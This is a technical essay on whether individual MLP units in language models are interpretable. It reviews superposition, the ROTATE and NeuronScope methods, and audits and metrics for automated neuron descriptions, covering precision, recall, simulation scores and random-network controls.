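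Real layers are much larger. If a layer of 4,096 units gave each of 100,000 features a random set of 20 units, fewer than one in ten pairs of features would share a unit, so features would rarely be confused with each other. But each unit would take part in about 490 features. Its top 20 excerpts could come from 20 different subjects, and a rater would be right to give it 0 out of 14. Reading more excerpts would not help, because the features that share a unit are grouped arbitrarily. The information would be in the combinations of units, and researchers would need a second model to recover them.

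A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this can happen when features are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with units, when the network represents features non-linearly, or when it composes representations from parts without having separate features. Refuting superposition is therefore not enough to show that units are readable.

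### Cammarata's case for single units

Cammarata was one of the researchers who found the original evidence for superposition, and he now thinks they misread it. In the key example, from the image classifier InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread across several units for dogs. He and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of those units so that later units could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit reads that combination. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second.

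InceptionV1's last layer had been another reason for pessimism, since almost none of its units were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. With the same model size and training data, but with later architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, he finds that 99 to 100 percent of the units in that layer are easy to interpret.

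He also trained versions of the improved model over a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that units in the smallest models covered broader categories. A small model might have one unit for all cars, while a larger one has separate units for particular kinds. If networks combined unrelated things when they ran short of units, the smallest models should have had the most confusing units. This is probably the best evidence in the essay, because the two accounts predict different results. It comes from image classifiers, though, and a language model has to represent far more than a classifier does.

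Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative sides of a unit's activation separately and calls each side a pole. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, and says the exact percentages depend on where the thresholds are set.

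These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023, since the models, tools and standards all differ. Counting each pole separately also makes units look more specialized. Unit 9,005 in Gemma would count as two poles with one job each rather than one unit with two unrelated jobs. If 90 percent of poles have one job, and a unit's two poles are independent of each other, only 81 percent of units have one job at each pole.

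Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit comes to detect new things by building on what it already detects. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A reader who saw only the "iy" and "do it yourself" excerpts would probably call them unrelated.

Enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two things, so a researcher who makes up the steps after seeing the excerpts has shown very little. Cammarata's evidence is better because he followed units during training. If a unit starts responding to "diy" between the other two, the chain is part of how it developed. Superposition gives no reason to expect that order. Anyone who has only the finished model can't check the order.

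### Rotating a weight vector

During this dispute, other researchers looked for ways to split a mixed unit into readable parts. In April 2026, Avrahamy and colleagues published ROTATE, a method that works on one weight vector at a time without running any text through the model. It searches for nearby directions whose word scores have higher kurtosis, meaning a few tokens stand out more sharply from the rest.

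An invented example shows why this can separate themes. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. Ten are about cooking and have the vector (1, 0), ten are about law and have the vector (0, 1), and the other 980 have the vector (0, 0). A unit with weight vector w = (1, 1) gives all 20 cooking and law tokens a score of 1, so its word list mixes the two themes, and the kurtosis of its scores is 45. If we turn w until it points along (1, 0) and keep its length, only the cooking tokens have non-zero scores, and the kurtosis rises to 95.

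Looking for high kurtosis alone could lead anywhere, including to directions that have nothing to do with the unit. The method therefore minimises

loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of the scores of v) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where v is the new direction and λ sets how much peaked scores matter compared with staying close to w. In the example, with λ = 0.5, the loss is −1.91 at w itself and −1.99 at the cooking direction, so the method prefers to turn. The sharper list is worth more than the penalty for moving 45 degrees.

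The method gets v by multiplying w by a matrix

R = I − 2hhᵀ / |h|²,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and h is a vector with d entries that the program adjusts step by step. Strictly speaking, R reflects w instead of rotating it, but a single reflection can turn a vector into any other vector of the same length. Composing two reflections to get a true rotation gave almost identical results.

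Repeated runs tend to find the same theme, so after each run the method masks every token whose score lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. Later runs then cannot raise the kurtosis with the same words. Avrahamy and colleagues do this 50 times per vector and call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. Together, the 50 channels nearly reproduce the direction of the original vector w, with a cosine above 0.95. Subtracting each channel from w is more common than masking tokens, but it reproduced w less well.

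The evaluation covered 100 random units in each of four layers. To test faithfulness, a language model described each channel from its top words and activating texts, then wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the unit's activations were significantly higher on the texts that fitted. To test completeness, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the unit and had to choose which of five descriptions explained the activation. One described the unit's channel that best matched the text, and the other four came from other units, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The comparison used features learned by sparse autoencoders, described in two ways, and the table gives the better result for each layer.

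| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, learned features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, learned features | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

With both kinds of description included, the learned features' faithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.49. ROTATE did better in all four layers, but in three of them about 40 to 55 percent of its channels failed the faithfulness test.

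Removing a channel from the gate vector brought the unit's activation close to zero on texts that matched that channel, but left it almost unchanged on texts that matched other channels. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed a channel from the output vector and had the model put the result into words, that channel's words became 87 to 90 percent less frequent. Removing a different channel made them somewhat more frequent. So the channels seem to separate parts of the unit's behaviour.

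Avrahamy and colleagues tried splitting the ordinary word lists of 20 units into groups by taking the top 50 tokens, masking them, taking the next 50, and so on. Faithfulness was 0.10, and completeness was 4 percent, well below guessing. These results are unsurprising, since a list that mixes cooking and law will mix them in both the top 50 and the next 50. A person who sorted the words by meaning might do better.

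But sorting could not recover most of what ROTATE finds. In a sample of 20 gate vectors from Gemma, 97.1 percent of the channels' top tokens ranked below 200th on the unit's own list, so a reader of that list would never see them. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. These tokens therefore score barely higher on the original vector as a whole than tokens chosen at random. The tests on real text have to establish that the unit responds to them, because a tidy list from ROTATE is not enough by itself.

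ROTATE also cannot determine how many functions a unit has. Avrahamy and colleagues run it a fixed 50 times on every vector to avoid estimating how polysemantic each unit is. Because the method looks for peaks in word scores, it misses functions that do not involve particular words, such as tracking position in a text.

### Splitting a description into parts

*NeuronScope*, from January 2026, starts from highlighted text instead of weights. It collects the passages that most activate a unit and has a language model draft a broad description that keeps every plausible cue. A second step splits the description into single conditions, such as "fires on a preposition" or "fires where the text gives a cause". The program turns each condition into a vector, groups similar ones, and treats each group as a separate meaning. A language model then revises each group's description over several rounds,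 using its earlier attempts and their scores, so that the description better predicts the unit's activations.

The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 0.517 to 0.619. The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per unit in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

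NeuronScope's five groups per unit in Llama may not conflict with Cammarata's one main job per pole. The method groups the conditions in a description rather than the passages themselves, and it starts from a description meant to be inclusive, so a model that writes longer drafts may produce more groups for the same unit. Two groups can also be aspects of one job. For example, a unit for the phrase "because of" might get one group for causes and another for prepositions, although the same two words activate it every time. The count would be easier to interpret if NeuronScope had also included units with a single known trigger, to show how many groups the method produces for them.

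### Weak activations

A unit looks more mixed when its weak activations are included. The invented chess unit, for example, also responds weakly to many other kinds of numbered items. Cammarata says that weak activations usually add related things like these. A unit for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and the Titanic unit fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he found that about 97 percent of units in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that these samples were small.

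A reader can ignore weak activations only if they have little effect on the model's predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' activations to zero at each token, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. They also conclude that most units have one dominant mode, though some are "genuinely polysemantic".

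inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with the same kind of measurement on 23 open models. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many units each model had to keep on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But larger models have many more units, so the number needed per token went up.

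| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share supports Goodfire's side more than the title suggests, since each unit matters on fewer tokens as models grow. But 21.5 percent is still a lot. If the largest Gemma 3 model has to keep that share of its units on each token, the average unit is kept on about one token in five. Twenty top excerpts are a tiny and extreme sample of so many tokens. The study does not show what the unit responds to in the rest. It could be responding weakly to the same thing as in the top excerpts, as Cammarata believes, or to something unrelated.

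inneratom-ai also question how far the result from a mixture-of-experts model applies elsewhere. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert counted, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active units under their rule, not 7.8 percent. The router may also make units look cleaner than they are. If it sends an expert nothing but programming text, that expert's units have no chance to fire on anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and they have not yet tested the 90 percent estimate itself.

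### What counts as one concept

Unit 9,005 promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting" when its activation is negative. The phrase "it wasn't until 1817" connects these words, which could look like a mixture of negation and time in a bare list. Tigges and colleagues mention a unit that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. From the same excerpts, one reader might conclude that it has two unrelated functions, another might point out that Colorado has tornadoes, and a third might notice that "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado".

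Tigges and colleagues accept that the label "polysemantic" can depend on such choices. They prefer to ask what a unit does in the model's computation, by tracing the units that activate it and the units that use its output. Cammarata similarly thinks that why things share a unit matters more than how many do. That seems right, because knowing some of the things a unit responds to helps a reader guess at others if they are related, but not if they share the unit through superposition.

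People find themes easily, so the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job needs a limit on what "one job" can mean. One way to set a limit would be to mix real units with fake ones, each made by combining excerpts from two real units chosen at random, and have judges rate them all without knowing which are which. The 90 percent figure would mean little if the judges also found one main job in most of the fakes, but it would be impressive if they rarely did, even without an agreed definition of a concept.

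### Judging a unit by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by looking at what a unit contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They read output vectors through the Jacobian lens and test their interpretations by switching units off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once.

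They also revisit the other two objections to single units. A unit's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers they moved it to, so researchers may not need a new interpretation for each layer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many units, but those units generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact that involves many units can still be readable.

The result on unrelated concepts is hard to reconcile with the idea that a unit takes part in 490 arbitrary features. Such a unit adds the same vector every time it fires with a given sign, so its vector would have to contain a small part of each feature. The vector should look like a mixture of unrelated concepts when read alone, and the right feature would stand out only when the other 19 units for that feature also fired.

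But the 1 percent figure counts only cases in which two concepts appear at the same time, so it does not measure how many units are polysemantic. Unit 9,005's two roles would not count, because its activation is never both positive and negative at the same token. And a reader cannot find a second concept in a vector that promotes no recognisable words.

The "John" unit is clearly polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but it has one simple effect on the output, which is to promote the word "John". That effect is enough to explain why the model wrote "John". However, anyone using the unit to detect discussions of password cracking would get false positives, because it also activates on passages from the New Testament.

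Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used units both to steer a model and to detect harmful text. Adding units' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. As detectors, units generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results fit the idea that what a unit adds is less mixed than what activates it, though the labels may also explain why the classifiers did better.

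### The case for learned features

Shone and Dunlap studied units in Anthropic's fellowship programme, but not everyone at Anthropic has moved back to units. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, still described units as tending to be polysemantic. It replaces the units of a one-layer model with 4,096 learned features and multiplies out the weights between tokens, features and predictions. The weights between features were generally easier to read than those between units.

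However, learned features do not always give readable word lists. One feature in that model responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its strongest weights to the vocabulary are for Arabic-script tokens. These connections have almost no useful effect on the model's predictions. They probably arise because all the features share a residual stream of only 256 entries, so some of them interfere. A feature for Chinese text does not have this problem, and its strongest weights are for pieces of Chinese characters.

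The clearer picture in the study also has many more parts. Writing out every connection turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Removing the least effective 70 percent barely changed the model's loss, but the connections that helped its predictions still outnumbered the original model's parameters. Researchers who read units directly have far fewer parts to examine and do not have to worry about what a second model has left out or added.

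ROTATE's better scores are not strong evidence against learned features. The sparse autoencoders in that comparison were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split a unit's weights, and each unit got only 15 features, compared with 50 channels from ROTATE. A fairer test would use learned features for their intended purpose of describing the model's state on a given text.

The two approaches might suit different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model but not in its units. Compression is much more useful in the stream, which has fewer entries than a single feed-forward layer has units and holds what every layer adds. She thinks compressing information in the units as well would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would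 probably not be worthwhile. She also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components yielded fewer active components in the feed-forward layers than there are units. If she is right, researchers could often read a feed-forward layer one unit at a time, but would still need learned features or a lens to read the stream its units draw on.

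## Testing an interpretation drawn from the displays

Researchers summarize both units and learned features in short descriptions, such as "fires on legal terms". They base each description on a few excerpts or a word list, so it is a hypothesis about the text they have not read. A unit with this description may also fire on other things, or stay inactive on most legal terms. Its activation may depend on something narrower than the description suggests, and the model may not use the unit when it writes about law.

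### Precision, recall, simulation and intervention

Precision is the share of a unit's firings that fit the description. Recall is the share of fitting text on which the unit fires. Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 passages through a model and sorts them as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Unit fires | Unit does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with a legal term | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
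| Passage without one | 20 | 98,980 | 99,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Precision is 180 out of 200, or 90 percent, but recall is only 180 out of 1,000, or 18 percent. "Legal terms" is a poor description of this unit even though nearly everything that makes it fire is a legal term. Perhaps it responds only to the language of contracts. Coloured excerpts could not reveal the low recall, because they all come from passages on which the unit fires. To measure recall, the researcher has to collect legal passages without first looking at the unit's activation.

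The F1 score, which stays close to the lower of precision and recall, is only 0.30. Accuracy is not a useful measure for a unit that fires so rarely. Always guessing that the unit doesn't fire would be right on 99.8 percent of the passages, which is higher than the 99.2 percent achieved by guessing from the description.

Papers differ in which measure they call precision. The definitions above treat the unit as a detector of legal terms. The scores given earlier for *Neuron to Graph* instead treat the description as a predictor of when the unit fires. That swaps precision and recall, so this description has a precision of 18 percent and a recall of 90 percent.

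Both measures reduce the activation to a yes or a no. Simulation is a more demanding test, in which a person or a language model uses the description to predict the unit's activation at each token of a text. The researcher then compares the predictions with the real values.

In an intervention, the researcher changes the unit's activation while the model runs, often by ablation, and checks whether the output changes as expected. A description such as "fires on legal terms" covers only the input, so the researcher also has to guess how the unit affects the output, perhaps by making "plaintiff" more likely. If ablation changes nothing, either the description or the guess may be wrong.

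### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Simulation became the standard test with OpenAI's 2023 project, in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first wrote a short description of each unit from excerpts that listed every token with its activation. In a second prompt, it received the description and some text without the activations, and predicted the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The predicted value was the average of the numbers on this scale, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gave to each. If it gave "8" a probability of 70 percent and "0" a probability of 30 percent, the prediction was 5.6.

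The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a,

r = Σ(p_i − p̄)(a_i − ā) / √(Σ(p_i − p̄)² × Σ(a_i − ā)²),

where i runs over the tokens and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that predicted and real activations rise and fall together exactly. Their sizes need not match, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for activations of 2, 4 and 6 also score 1. A score of 0.8 means that the predictions, suitably rescaled, account for 64 percent of the variance in the activations.

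More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly. The average score was 0.151. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on the unit's activations on them. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

The choice of test text inflates even the high scores. Half the excerpts contained the unit's strongest activations, and the other half were random excerpts, on which most units barely activate. A description could therefore score well by fitting only the strongest activations.

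Huang, Geiger and colleagues, whose audit of these descriptions comes next, give an example of a unit that fires on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what fits this description leaves the unit inactive. The score would reveal the mistake only if "2001" turned up in one of the test excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is

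1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5 percent.

In the other 99.5 percent of cases, the faulty description could get a perfect score. EleutherAI, a research group that later developed cheaper tests, describes a related fault. If a unit fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

Scoring on random excerpts alone removes the advantage of the strongest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tried this on learned features and got significantly lower scores than with the mixture, though the features still scored higher than the alternatives. However, a feature that rarely fires may be inactive in nearly all random excerpts, which leaves little to predict.

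A researcher can also raise the score by choosing what to describe. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, the OpenAI team started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description better. The resulting directions scored an average of 0.718. This might mean that directions are easier to describe than units, or just that searching for high scores produces them.

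### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions they found with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, so that the researchers could see whether the unit fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the unit did fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the description. When they checked the resulting sentences by hand, more than 95 percent were valid.

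The units fired on 64 percent of the fitting sentences, and only 50 percent of their firings fitted the description. The paper calls these figures precision and recall, respectively, because it treats the description as the predictor. The average F1 score was 0.56. Pairing descriptions with random units gave an average of 0.00, so the descriptions did contain information about their units.

One unit had the description "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another unit, which supposedly responded to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself", and also fired in a sentence about turning a doorknob.

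Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing. This low threshold probably makes the 50 percent figure look worse than it should, since many of the firings that did not fit the description may have been weak. It also makes the 64 percent figure more damaging, because the unit did not reach even a weak positive activation on over a third of the fitting sentences. GPT-4's score did not help identify the reliable descriptions either. Its correlation with F1 among these 300 was −0.1, although one would expect only a weak correlation when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1.

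Several units together might represent a concept better than one does. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of 16 units whose descriptions were close to the one under test, which raised the average F1 to 0.73. But a classifier trained on 16 random units from the same layer reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from using more units rather than from choosing them by their descriptions.

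For the intervention tests, the researchers grouped about 27 percent of the descriptions under numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They chose tasks that depend on each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. They copied activations from one prompt into another. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a unit represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

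They did this with larger and larger groups of units, chosen in three ways. Choosing the units with the best-scoring descriptions of the concept worked about as well as choosing at random on most tasks, but better than chance for numbers. Choosing units whose activations tracked the concept in the test prompts worked much better on every task. In the first layer, the 20 percent that tracked it most closely accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

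So the failure was mostly in the descriptions. The model had units that mattered for these tasks, but searching the descriptions for "locations" would not have found them. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single unit changed the answer, and they doubt that single units are the right thing to study. Miller and Neo's " an" unit in GPT-2 Large shows that some units have large effects by themselves, though they found it by its effect and not from the displays.

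### Better descriptions and easier excerpts

Choi and colleagues kept OpenAI's simulation score but improved how the descriptions were written. For each unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions from different sets of top excerpts. A second model, fine-tuned to predict activations, simulated the unit from each candidate, and Choi and colleagues chose the candidate whose simulated activations correlated best with the real ones. This cost about 4.6 cents per unit, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

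The researchers compared the results with a human expert's descriptions of 100 random units. The expert was one of them and had scored highest of the four people who tried the task. The expert could see the simulation scores and revise each description to raise them, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each unit.

| Who wrote the description | Average score with the fine-tuned simulator | Average score with an ordinary prompted model |
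|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, best of 25 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The automatic descriptions scored higher than the expert's with both simulators. But the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with the other, a far larger gap than that between the automatic and expert descriptions. Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may teach a simulator links between wording and activations that mean nothing to people. The fine-tuned simulator had also been trained on automatic descriptions like those it was scoring.

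The difference between 0.61 and OpenAI's average of 0.151 from 18 months earlier does not show that descriptions became four times better. The two projects used different models and different text, and 20 of the 25 excerpts Choi and colleagues used for scoring contained the unit's strongest activations, compared with half of OpenAI's. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not represent a unit's full range. In use, they found units with descriptions about the Bible that were active on unrelated text.

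### What the word list adds to the excerpts

All the descriptions so far came from excerpts, which may be why they did so badly in the intervention tests. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave the describing model, GPT-4o-mini, a nearest-word list as well. Each list contained the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked tokens for a unit's output vector. They also tried a list of the tokens whose scores changed most when they fixed the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts.

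For their input test, another language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first set. The results for 2,560 random units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| What the describing model saw | Descriptions that passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Top excerpts | 85.6% |
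| Nearest-word list | 71.2% |
| Tokens whose scores changed most | 74.0% |
| Top excerpts and nearest-word list | 86.7% |
| Top excerpts and tokens whose scores changed most | 87.2% |

The descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score did best, at 89.8 percent. The test is not hard to pass, since a description unrelated to the unit would give the right set the higher average about half the time. Even so, a word list made entirely from weights was a fair guide to what activated a unit. Adding the list to the excerpts improved the result by only about one percentage point, within the margin of error.

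The word lists were more useful for describing effects on output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed a unit or a learned feature at a high activation while the model continued phrases such as "I think", then did the same for two others chosen at random. A judge model was given a description of the first and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For learned features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked the right set 49.2 percent of the time with descriptions based on excerpts, and 56.5 percent with those based on nearest-word lists. Combining the sources gave better results on both tests than using any one alone.

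In feed-forward layers, even the best methods reached only 45 to 50 percent on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these layers change the stream gradually, which makes it hard to steer the model with a single unit or feature. They also describe the output test as fairly noisy.

In one of their examples, a feature fires on text about competition in business and finance, while its word list is about war. A reader would expect it to promote business vocabulary from the excerpts alone, or to fire on battles from the list alone, but with both would think of trade wars and bidding wars. In a hand check of 100 learned features whose descriptions passed both tests, the excerpts and the word list gave similar descriptions for 41. For 23 the two combined into a fuller meaning, as here, for another 23 the list gave a more general version of what the excerpts showed, and for 13 there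 was no clear relation. Shone and Dunlap's "John" unit shows the risk of relying on excerpts alone, as its description, from Choi and colleagues' database, did not mention "John".

### Features that stay silent on fitting text

Descriptions of learned features did much worse on the input test than descriptions of units. For features in Gemma's residual stream, only about 57 percent of the descriptions written from excerpts passed. For the rest, sentences written to match the description activated the feature no more than neutral sentences did.

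Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which counts a tie as a failure. A learned feature has an activation of exactly zero on most text, so both averages can be zero. A unit nearly always has some activation, so it seldom ties. But a tie at zero still means that none of the five sentences written to fit the description activated the feature. The most likely reason is that the description leaves out a condition that all the top excerpts happened to meet, such as a particular word or style of writing.

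The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists several measures for detecting this kind of failure, including the purity and responsiveness scores of Puri and colleagues (2025). Some researchers test features on distractors, which are texts close to the description that should not activate the feature.

Conversely, a feature can fire on text that no corpus search had found. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 learned features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data, so there were no excerpts to examine. They built prompts from the features' word lists and got 62 percent of the features in the residual stream to fire, but only 9 percent of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the features that fired needed only the start-of-text marker and one token from the list.

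### Networks that have learned nothing

A description can also pass its tests without revealing anything about what the model has learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found regions that appeared to respond to emotion. They had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that the study of neural networks has the same problem, because many of its methods yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against stated alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

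In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran such a control on learned features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were ones where the feature fires.

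In many settings, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of "river" got unrelated vectors. The scores fell close to chance, which shows that the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

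A random network still has structure because it treats the same token in much the same way each time. A feature that fires only on "river" can therefore appear without training, and it is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of features for topics or meanings.

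The same objection applies to single units, which Heap and colleagues did not test. A unit in an untrained network could also earn an accurate high score for "fires on the word river", but it would be much less likely to earn one for separating riverbanks from banks with money in them. It would help if researchers reported, next to every average score, how well a simple list of the tokens that a unit fires on does on the same test.

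### Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Three years after the audit of GPT-2, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire reported much better results for single units. In the experts chosen for each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 units active in each layer. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6 percent less probability.

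This result affects how one should judge descriptions, although it is not about them. Testing on top excerpts makes a description look better than it is because it leaves out the weak activations. If those activations hardly affect the model, leaving them out does less harm. Tigges and colleagues make this argument, and find that most of a unit's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that units give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

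There are two reasons for caution about the 92.2 percent. First, it leaves out the shared expert. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared expert's units together with the others, the model had to keep 12 percent of them, rather than 7.8 percent, to stay within the same rise in loss, though that is still a small share. Second, an average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. Part of Tigges and colleagues' study deals with restoring the model's reasoning through activations in which both of a unit's readings are negative. Such activations are small in a gated unit, as with the "again" unit in OLMo-7B, so a rule that removes the weakest activations will tend to remove them.

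For the descriptions, they had AI agents run experiments on a unit instead of only reading its excerpts. They then tested the results in several ways:

- A judge model with the description decided whether the unit would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the unit token by token in its strong range. Substituting these values for the real activations recovered 73 percent of the damage from ablating the unit, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
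- A model wrote new text from the description. This text activated the units more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Suppose, for example, that ablating a unit raises the loss by 0.010 and that the best possible simulation would undo 0.008 of that. A simulation that scores 73 percent would then undo about 0.0058, or 58 percent of the total increase in loss.

This is a better test than correlation because it gives most weight to the tokens where the unit affects the prediction. It still checks only when the unit fires and how strongly. The simulated activation multiplies the unit's real output vector, which has the correct effect whether or not the description mentions it. A description that perfectly explains what activates the "John" unit could therefore score well without including the word "John".

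### What random text makes easy

A description can reach about 95 percent accuracy with a recall of only 18 percent, as the invented unit at the start of this section shows. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of passages on which the unit fires and random passages on which it does not, and answers "fires" whenever a passage contains a legal term. The judge classifies 90 percent of the firing passages correctly. Only 820 of the 99,800 other passages contain a legal term, so the judge classifies 99.2 percent of those correctly. The overall accuracy is 94.6 percent.

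If the inactive passages were all about law instead, the judge would get every one of them wrong, and accuracy would fall to 45 percent even though the description was the same. Random text is easy to reject, even with a vague description of the topic, because almost none of it resembles what activates a given unit.

The judge's 95 percent accuracy shows that the descriptions fit the firings. If half the passages contained firings, the judge must have been right about at least 90 percent of those, even if it made no mistakes on the random text. In the GPT-2 audit, only half of the firings fit the descriptions, though the comparison favors Goodfire because Huang and colleagues counted even the weakest firings. The good simulation result also makes very vague descriptions unlikely, but it concerns strong activations, and an overly broad description fails mainly on text where the unit is inactive.

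A high score against random text isn't guaranteed, either. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a similar test on 100 randomly chosen units from each of several small models. GPT-4o-mini described each unit from its top excerpts, then judged which of 20 new examples, half of them activating, activated the unit. Average accuracy was 0.866 in a model built to keep only a few units active at a time, 43 percent higher than in an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model's accuracy was therefore about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Goodfire studied a much larger model and had agents experiment on each unit, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in scores comes from the units and how much from the effort put into describing them.

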